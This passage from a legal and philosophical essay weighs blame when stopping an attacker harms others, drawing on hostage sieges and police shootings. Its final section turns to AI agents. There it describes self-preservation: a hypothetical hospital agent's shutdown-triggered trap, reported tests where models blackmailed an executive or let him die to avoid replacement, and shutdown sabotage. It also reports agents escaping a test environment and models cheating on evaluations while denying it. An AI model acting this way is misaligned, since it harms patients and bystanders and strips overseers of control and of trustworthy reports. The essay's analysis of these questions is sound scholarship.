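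A rough calculation shows how the decision could be right and the operation still at fault. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that, without an assault, an explosion would have killed all 800 hostages. The expected number of deaths from holding back would then have been 160, more than the 130 who died. The assault would have been proportionate even as badly run as it was. If good medical care would have kept the deaths to 50, however, the state would still have to answer for the other 80. (The 20 per cent and the 50 are invented, since nobody can know either figure.)

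In September 2004, militants seized a school in Beslan, in the Russian republic of North Ossetia, on the first day of term. They took about 1,100 hostages, most of them children. On the third day, bombs exploded in the gymnasium. Hostages ran, the militants shot at them, and the security forces attacked. According to IBTimes UK, 184 children were killed.

In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia on almost every point. The judges accepted that using force was justified once the militants were killing hostages. But the security forces fired flame-throwers, grenade launchers and a tank cannon at buildings where people were still captive. The Court held by five votes to two that this was more force than was absolutely necessary, according to Irish Legal News' *Russians suffered article 2 violations over Beslan failings, rules Strasbourg*.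 No one had formally taken command, which led to serious coordination mistakes.

The failures began before the siege. The Council of Europe explains that local authorities had enough information to expect an attack on a school or similar institution on or around the day it happened, but did not try to intercept the attackers, improve security at the school or warn the public.

| Question | Chlorakas, 1993 | Moscow, 2002 | Beslan, 2004 |
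|---|---|---|---|
| Was the decision to use force acceptable? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Were the weapons acceptable? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was the operation well enough planned and run? | Yes | No | No |
| Was the medical care adequate? | No separate finding | No | No separate finding |
| Was the investigation adequate? | No separate finding | No | No |

In all three cases the Court accepted the decision to go in. One reason may be that each captor had threatened to kill people and seemed able to do it. Another is that the Court is reluctant to second-guess a decision made in an emergency. It might defer less to a state that stormed a building when negotiations were going well.

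The militants' guilt did not reduce what Russia owed their hostages. This fits the view that every victim's life keeps its full weight, but it is harder to reconcile with Gewirth's principle, at least for the hostages whom the militants shot at Beslan. The militants chose to shoot them, but Russia was still in breach because it had ignored the warnings.

### When stopping the attackers kills the passengers

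In Moscow, the gas endangered the hostages, but it was also meant to save them. A missile fired at a hijacked airliner kills the passengers for the sake of people on the ground. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that somebody intended to use to kill people, and six people challenged the law.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) that the Aviation Security Act's power to shoot down aircraft violated the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity, insofar as it affected innocent people on board. Parliament had also lacked the authority to pass such a rule, according to the court's *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

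The judges reasoned that by shooting down the plane, the state would violate the passengers' dignity, because it would be treating them as mere objects and using their deaths to save other people. This held even if the passengers had only minutes to live, because the constitution protects a life however short it will be. Officials on the ground could also seldom be sure what was happening in the cabin. If only the attackers were on board, the judges saw no violation of dignity, since shooting them down would hold them to the consequences of their own choice.

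This is stricter than any of the four main views of the stopper's responsibility. Even if each passenger's death counts in full, shooting down a plane with 100 people on board could be proportionate if it would otherwise kill 3,000. The passengers would die in the crash anyway, so if the air force is right about the hijackers' plans, the missile shortens their lives by only a few minutes, and very little of the harm is arranged harm.

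The claim that the state uses the passengers is also doubtful. Their deaths do not protect the people on the ground, so on the usual definition those deaths are a side effect. The point about uncertainty is stronger, but it does not support an absolute ban, since even a modest chance of 3,000 deaths can outweigh 100 deaths.

The ruling is easier to defend as a limit on what a state may authorise in advance. A government that passes such a law tells every future passenger that it may kill them if that would save enough other people. The judges did not decide whether a pilot who fired anyway would be guilty of a crime, nor did they extend their reasoning to war. A person could therefore agree with them about the law and still think the pilot deserved no blame.

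### How English law judges a mistaken shot

Suppose a police marksman outside a besieged house sees someone at a window with a dark object and shoots, believing that the person is the kidnapper and the object is a gun. In fact he has shot the hostage, who was holding a phone. A colleague had told him over the radio a minute earlier that the hostage was at that window, but he was not paying attention.

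If prosecutors charge the marksman with murder, the jury must judge him on the facts as he honestly believed them to be. His belief need not be reasonable, although jurors may doubt that he really held an absurd one. The force he used must still be reasonable for the situation he thought he was in. The jury would probably acquit him.

The hostage's family could have a better chance in a civil court. In January 1998 a Sussex police officer shot dead James Ashley, who was naked and unarmed, during an early-morning raid on his flat. The officer said he had fired in self-defence, and a criminal court acquitted him of murder. When the family sued, the House of Lords held in *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008) that a mistaken belief in an attack is a defence to a civil claim for battery only if it is reasonable as well as honest. The police also have to prove the defence, whereas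 in a criminal trial the prosecution has to disprove it.

Lord Scott explained that criminal and civil courts have different purposes. An honest mistake may be a good reason not to punish the person who made it, but it is a much weaker reason to set aside the victim's right not to be shot. In the terms used earlier, an officer needs only an excuse to go free under the criminal test, while the civil test comes closer to requiring a justification.

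The chief constable had already admitted negligence and agreed to pay damages, so the family had little more money to gain. The Law Lords still voted three to two to let them pursue the battery claim, because the family had a legitimate interest in learning whether the shooting itself was unlawful.

The same question later arose in a police disciplinary case. In December 2015 a Metropolitan Police officer known as W80 shot Jermaine Baker, who was part of a plot to free a prisoner from a van in north London. W80 said he thought Baker was reaching for a gun. Baker had no gun, but there was an imitation firearm in the back of the car. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that disciplinary panels should use the civil test, under which an officer who makes an honest but unreasonable mistake can be guilty of misconduct. In October 2025 the government announced that it would switch to the criminal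 test, so the ruling may not govern later cases.

| Proceedings | What the marksman's mistake must be to protect him |
|---|---|
| Murder trial | Honest |
| Civil claim for battery | Honest and reasonable |
| Police discipline, under the 2023 ruling | Honest and reasonable |

These tests apply when an officer is mistaken about the threat. If the marksman had correctly identified the kidnapper but his bullet had gone through the wall and killed the hostage, her family would more naturally sue for negligence. The court would then decide whether the police had taken reasonable care for her safety, and it could examine the whole operation. Officers in London shot Jean Charles de Menezes in 2005 after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. Prosecutors charged none of them, but in 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police as an organisation of failing to protect the public's health and safety.

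The hostage's family therefore cannot infer from an acquittal that the police acted well, or from a payment by the police that an officer committed a crime.

### Two American shootings

On 21 July 2018, Gene Atkins shot his grandmother at her home in Los Angeles and drove off in her car with an injured 17-year-old girl. He fired at the police twice during the chase, and they did not fire back. He then crashed outside a Trader Joe's supermarket in the Silver Lake district, got out and fired three shots at Officers Sinlen Tse and Sarah Winans. The two officers fired a total of eight shots as he ran for the door. One hit his elbow, and another, from Tse's gun, killed Melyda Corado, the shop's 27-year-old assistant manager.

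The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD officers who opened fire outside Trader Joe’s won’t be charged* (2020) reported that prosecutors cleared the officers. Both officers said they had not seen Corado, and Tse believed that Atkins was in front of a concrete wall that would stop any bullets that missed. But the officers knew that the shop was full of people. The prosecutors concluded that the officers were reacting to Atkins and that he was criminally responsible for Corado's death. The police chief and the city's Police Commission had already found that the shooting was within policy.

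Corado's father and brother sued, alleging that the officers had fired recklessly into a crowded shop. Their lawyer told Newsday that officers must consider the danger to bystanders and that these two had not. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the city had agreed to pay the family $9.5 million. The public thus paid for a death that prosecutors blamed on Atkins alone, though a settlement is not a finding of fault.

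Atkins's own case took eight years to reach a verdict. Prosecutors used the provocative-act doctrine because he had not fired the fatal shot. In June 2026 a jury acquitted him of first-degree murder, split 10–2 for conviction on second-degree murder, and convicted him of 40 other counts. According to MyNewsLA's *Man Convicted of Murder for Silver Lake Trader Joe's Shooting* (2026), a second jury convicted him of second-degree murder on 18 August after about three hours.

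Atkins's lawyer, Errol Cook, asked the second jury not to "transfer the blame" to his client and argued that a gun battle in the doorway was not a natural and probable consequence of what Atkins had done. The argument was weak, because Atkins had just fired at two police officers while running towards the door. On 14 October a judge sentenced him to more than 200 years to life (MyNewsLA, *Man Gets Life Sentence for Deadly Trader Joe's Shooting*, 2026).

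In the other case, only the police could face trial. On 5 December 2019, Lamar Alexander and Ronnie Jerome Hill robbed a jeweller's at gunpoint in Coral Gables, Florida. They fled, hijacked a UPS van and took its driver, Frank Ordonez, hostage. The police followed them into the next county, where the van got stuck in rush-hour traffic in Miramar. In the shootout there, 20 officers opened fire. Both robbers died, along with Ordonez, who was 27, and Rick Cutshaw, a 70-year-old on his way home from work.

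Investigators found that bullets from four Miami-Dade officers had hit Ordonez and that one of the four, Rodolfo Mirabal, had also hit Cutshaw. In 2024 a grand jury indicted all four for manslaughter. Judge Ernest Kollra dismissed the case against Jose Mateo in September 2025. *Judge accepts 'Stand Your Ground' defense in UPS driver fatal shooting case* (Ceballos, 2025) reports that Kollra held Mateo was "justified" in using deadly force and immune under Florida's "Stand Your Ground" law, which protects people who reasonably believe deadly force is necessary to prevent imminent death or serious injury. In March 2026, after five days of hearings in Mirabal's case, Kollra made the same ruling for Mirabal, Richard Santiesteban and Leslie Lee, according to the Broward County Circuit Court's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

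Prosecutors at first planned to appeal all four rulings but later dropped three of the appeals. Only Mirabal's case was still on appeal by 27 May 2026, according to Torres (2026) in *Broward prosecutors move forward with appeal of Miami-Dade deputy’s ‘Stand Your Ground’*. He is also the only one of the four whom the grand jury charged over Cutshaw's death.

The Broward State Attorney's Office (2026) argued that the immunity does not apply to the killing of bystanders, who "presented no danger to officers". It also pointed out that immunity differs from a defence, which the officers could still have presented to a jury. However Florida's statute should be read, the moral distinction between attackers and bystanders is sound. Like the officers who shot Gail Kinchen when Pagett used her as a shield, these officers needed a separate reason for firing towards people who had attacked nobody. They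 may have had one, such as the danger that the robbers would kill Ordonez or other drivers.

### Five duties

These cases support five duties for someone who knows, or ought to know, that stopping an agent may harm other people. No court has listed all five together, and most come from cases about states.

- *Verify the threat.* The commanders in *McCann* failed in this because they treated uncertain intelligence as fact. How much checking a stopper must do depends on the time available and on how many people she would endanger by being wrong.
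- *Look for a safer way.* The police in Chlorakas negotiated for hours before they stormed the flat. The safest moment may also come before there is anything to storm, as it did at Beslan.
- *Limit the harm.* A tank cannon cannot distinguish a militant from a child in the same room. In Los Angeles, Tse's belief about the concrete wall at least concerned the right question, although Corado died anyway.
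- *Treat the injured.* This duty is heaviest when the stopper chose the means of injury and had time to prepare, as in Moscow. Corado waited 35 minutes for paramedics, but Atkins was holding the shop, and the police did not know for nearly 20 minutes that anyone inside had been shot.
- *Account for the decision.* Russia never identified the gas, and its investigations of both sieges fell short. In Gail Kinchen's case, a judge accused the police of suppressing an internal report.

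Breaking one of these duties does not always make ending the siege wrong, and it does not always cause a death. The Russian authorities would have wronged the hostages by failing to investigate even if all of them had left the theatre unharmed. But if a hostage dies who would have lived with proper care, the rescuers share responsibility for that death, and the captor is no less guilty.

These duties can conflict. Checking a threat takes time in which the captor may act on it, and warning hundreds of doctors about the gas could have given away the assault. Rescuers should then balance the duties rather than abandon them. In Moscow, most of the conflict was avoidable. The authorities could have stocked equipment and organised transport without telling anyone why, and told the doctors what the gas was as soon as the assault began.

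Rescuers who expect years of investigation may also hesitate while hostages die. The European Court took this risk seriously in *Andronicou*, where it refused to demand perfect judgement from officers under fire. Commanders have less claim to that leniency when they have hours or days to decide which weapons to bring and whether to have ambulances waiting.

The duties are also stronger for some rescuers than for others. Police officers have a special duty to protect the public, and an occupying army has a similar duty to the people it governs. A neighbour who tackles a gunman has no training or ambulance crew, so it would be unfair to hold her to a rescue team's standards, though she still ought to check who is standing behind him.

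## When the agent that arranged the harm is an AI system

David Pagett went to prison for Gail Kinchen's death, and Gene Atkins for Melyda Corado's. In both cases police bullets killed the victim, but a person had created the danger and could be blamed for it. An AI system might be able to arrange a harm just as effectively even if blaming it would make no sense.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to run its computer network. The agent writes a script that will scramble the patients' drug charts if anyone disables its account. A supervisor sees the agent copying records to an outside server and disables the account. The charts are lost, and a patient dies after a nurse gives him the wrong dose. This case resembles Davis Lu's lockout, except that an AI agent set up the harm. The candidates for blame are the agent, the company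 that developed it, the hospital that deployed it, the IT manager who gave it access to the charts, and the supervisor.

### The agent and the people behind it

Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, argues that the law will have to treat advanced AI systems as actors rather than tools. He suggests giving them legal duties, as the law already does with corporations. But he calls their harmful acts purposeful only in a behaviourist sense, and does not claim they have real intentions or experiences. A legal duty might produce compensation for the patient's family if the agent owned anything, but it would not show that the agent deserves blame. Deserving blame seems to require being able to understand why the patient's life mattered.

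The IT manager is a better candidate for blame. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that a language model only produces output. If it outputs a request to send an email, another program has to send it. Somebody therefore had to connect the hospital's agent to the drug charts, and the manager is at fault if the agent's work did not require that access. The hospital may be at fault for keeping no backup charts. The developer may be at fault if its own tests had revealed this kind of behaviour and it sold the agent without a fix or a warning. Outsiders would often find that hard to check. Perez cites a review of 30 deployed agents in which 25 had no published results from internal safety tests.

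None of these people did what Lu did, because none of them meant to cause harm. A California prosecutor would also struggle to use the provocative-act doctrine, which since *Concha* has required that the defendant personally have malice. Civil negligence claims are more realistic, and a manufacturer can sometimes owe compensation for a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

### The responsibility gap

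The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can leave nobody responsible. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because one of them can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, neither can. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame people for what they could not control, and called the result a "responsibility gap".

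Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets. The officer who sent it could not predict its choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to be responsible for its deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

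Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp replied in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, nobody is to blame for some harms that autonomous machines cause, as with some accidents. For others, somebody is indirectly to blame, such as a developer or regulator who let people use a machine that was too dangerous. They think the real problem is that a machine may be less safe than it ought to be.

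This reply works well for the hospital. The owner of a vicious dog is to blame for letting it loose in a playground, even though he cannot predict whom it will bite. Likewise, the developer can be to blame without having foreseen the script, if it could have foreseen that the agent might do something seriously harmful to avoid being shut down. Whether it could have foreseen this depends on what was already known about such systems.

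### How AI systems behave when someone is about to replace them

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 leading models from several companies in a simulated office. Salib writes that in the main experiment each model worked as an email agent and learned that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it and was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. One Claude message warned Kyle that other people would receive details of the affair if he went ahead with the replacement. The threatened disclosure is an arranged harm, although Kyle would have been both the person who stopped the agent and the victim.

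In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would have saved him. The models cancelled it in about 60 per cent of runs on average, though Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Kyle's death would not be an arranged harm, because it would have kept the model from being replaced instead of resulting from the replacement.

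Anthropic called the server-room scenario "extremely contrived", and the researchers had deliberately left the models few peaceful ways to avoid replacement. But the threat of replacement clearly affected the models' behavior, since the only misconduct in control runs without it was a single leak of confidential information. The models also behaved better when they suspected a test, so the results may understate what they would do in a real office.

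Perez reviews later studies, whose results are mixed. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. Telling them to allow the shutdown did not reliably prevent this. But in a January 2026 benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, resistance to shutdown was one of the least common problems, at about 16 per cent. Perez says nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

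In the best-known incident of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment during an internal security test in July, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the program that graded them worked. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identified the model involved as a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Also in July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every leading model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably admitted it. A supervisor who asks an agent whether it has set a trap should therefore not rely on the answer.

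There appears to be no documented case outside a test of an AI system arranging for its own shutdown to cause harm. When Anthropic published its study, it knew of no real deployment in which a model had acted against the organization using it in the ways the study describes. This is only mildly reassuring, because people would discover a hidden script like the hospital's only if they inspected the agent's work or stopped the agent.

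The evidence makes it hard for a developer in 2026 to argue that nobody could have foreseen such a trap, although it does not show that such traps are likely. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than it was when Matthias wrote.

### Blame and the nearest human

Investigators at the hospital would find the supervisor's name in the log next to the command that set off the script, but no human author for the script itself. The developer could say it never wrote such code, and the hospital could say a trained employee was in charge.

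Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures despite having had little control, which protects the system and its makers. In a 2015 paper on automated aviation, she and Tim Hwang had called the same role a "liability sponge".

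Perez collects several findings that suggest the risk is serious. People who monitor a process that rarely needs them become less attentive, and they tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. A study of 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms concluded that the policies relied on checks people cannot perform. Crootof, Kaminski and Price add that designers have an incentive to keep a human involved even if that person has no effective way to intervene.

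The supervisor's blame, like that of the managers at the dam, depends on what she knew and whether she was careless, not on her being the nearest human. The failure to find a culprit further back would add to her share of the blame only under the fixed-sum assumption. The patient's family may understandably feel that somebody must answer for his death, but that feeling is not evidence about what she knew or could have done.

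A better argument for demanding more of her is that she may be the last safeguard. Blame cannot deter the agent, so perhaps overseers should have a stricter duty to check for traps, provided they have the time, training and access to do it. If she does not, the argument supports blaming the hospital, which can respond by hiring more staff and keeping backups.

The lack of a blameworthy arranger does cause trouble for two of the four views. Suppose that instead of a script, a second copy of the agent notices the shutdown and scrambles the charts. Under Gewirth's principle, the supervisor would be cleared if a human accomplice had knowingly chosen to do this. She loses that defence if software cannot know or intend anything in the relevant sense, even though her own decision was the same. This is another reason to doubt that her blame depends on the later choice.

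A discount for arranged harm has a similar problem, since it depends on somebody else's wrongdoing. If nobody did wrong, the supervisor has to count the patients' lives in full, which makes a stop harder to justify when she knows about the trap. The developer's carelessness could support a discount, but much more weakly than a kidnapper's malice would. Huemer's argument from incentives may hold up better, because it requires only that the arranger's behaviour depend on whether threats work. Software could meet that condition if developers train later systems on records of successful threats. On Bazargan's account, the hospital could not apply a discount anyway.

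The other two views need no adjustment, because neither makes the stopper's blame depend on the arranger's guilt.

### What shutdown laws require

Stopping an AI system can also do harm that nobody arranged. On 12 June 2026, according to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access to the public one returned only on 1 July. McEachran (2026) warned in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. Anyone drafting a shutdown law therefore has reason to consider what harm a stop might cause, even if no AI system ever arranges harm in advance.

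The main American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. Lieu's published text, dated ten days earlier, would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act once a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people, and a system's concealment of its intentions from a shutdown mechanism. The hospital's script might well qualify as concealment, but the bill would not cover the supervisor's decision because she works for a hospital, not an AI company.

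Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has held that power since 2 August 2026 (Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*).

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in force? | No | Yes |
| Does it protect someone who orders or carries out a stop in good faith from liability? | No | No |
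| Does it require a check for harms the stop would set off? | Not before an order | No |

The American bill comes closest to requiring a check in its instructions for writing the detailed rules. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system. An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, rather than to the harm the order might cause. The company must tell users how the order may affect them, but only after receiving it. It can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it must comply in the meantime or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

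The bill mentions "good-faith efforts" only as a factor in setting a company's penalty for breaking the rules. A company that set off a trap by obeying an order would have to find protection from lawsuits outside the bill. Other legislation already shields federal officials from most personal claims over acts within the scope of their jobs.

Other parts of the EU Act give slightly more guidance to whoever stops a system. Article 14 requires a high-risk AI system to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". A stop that scrambles drug charts would not leave the hospital in a safe state. Under Article 26, organisations using such a system must suspend it when they have reason to think it poses certain risks. But, as Perez observes, the Act does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what happens if someone orders one wrongly.

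By late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, had stalled in September when Rand Paul blocked it, according to Touchberry's *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026).

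Companies may take the overseer out of the decision before either bill passes. OpenAI told members of Congress in September that its staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert about an AI agent, and that it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems. If an automatic shutdown set off a trap like the hospital's, no supervisor's name would be in the log. The relevant decision would be the one OpenAI's staff made earlier about what should trigger a shutdown and what the program should check first.
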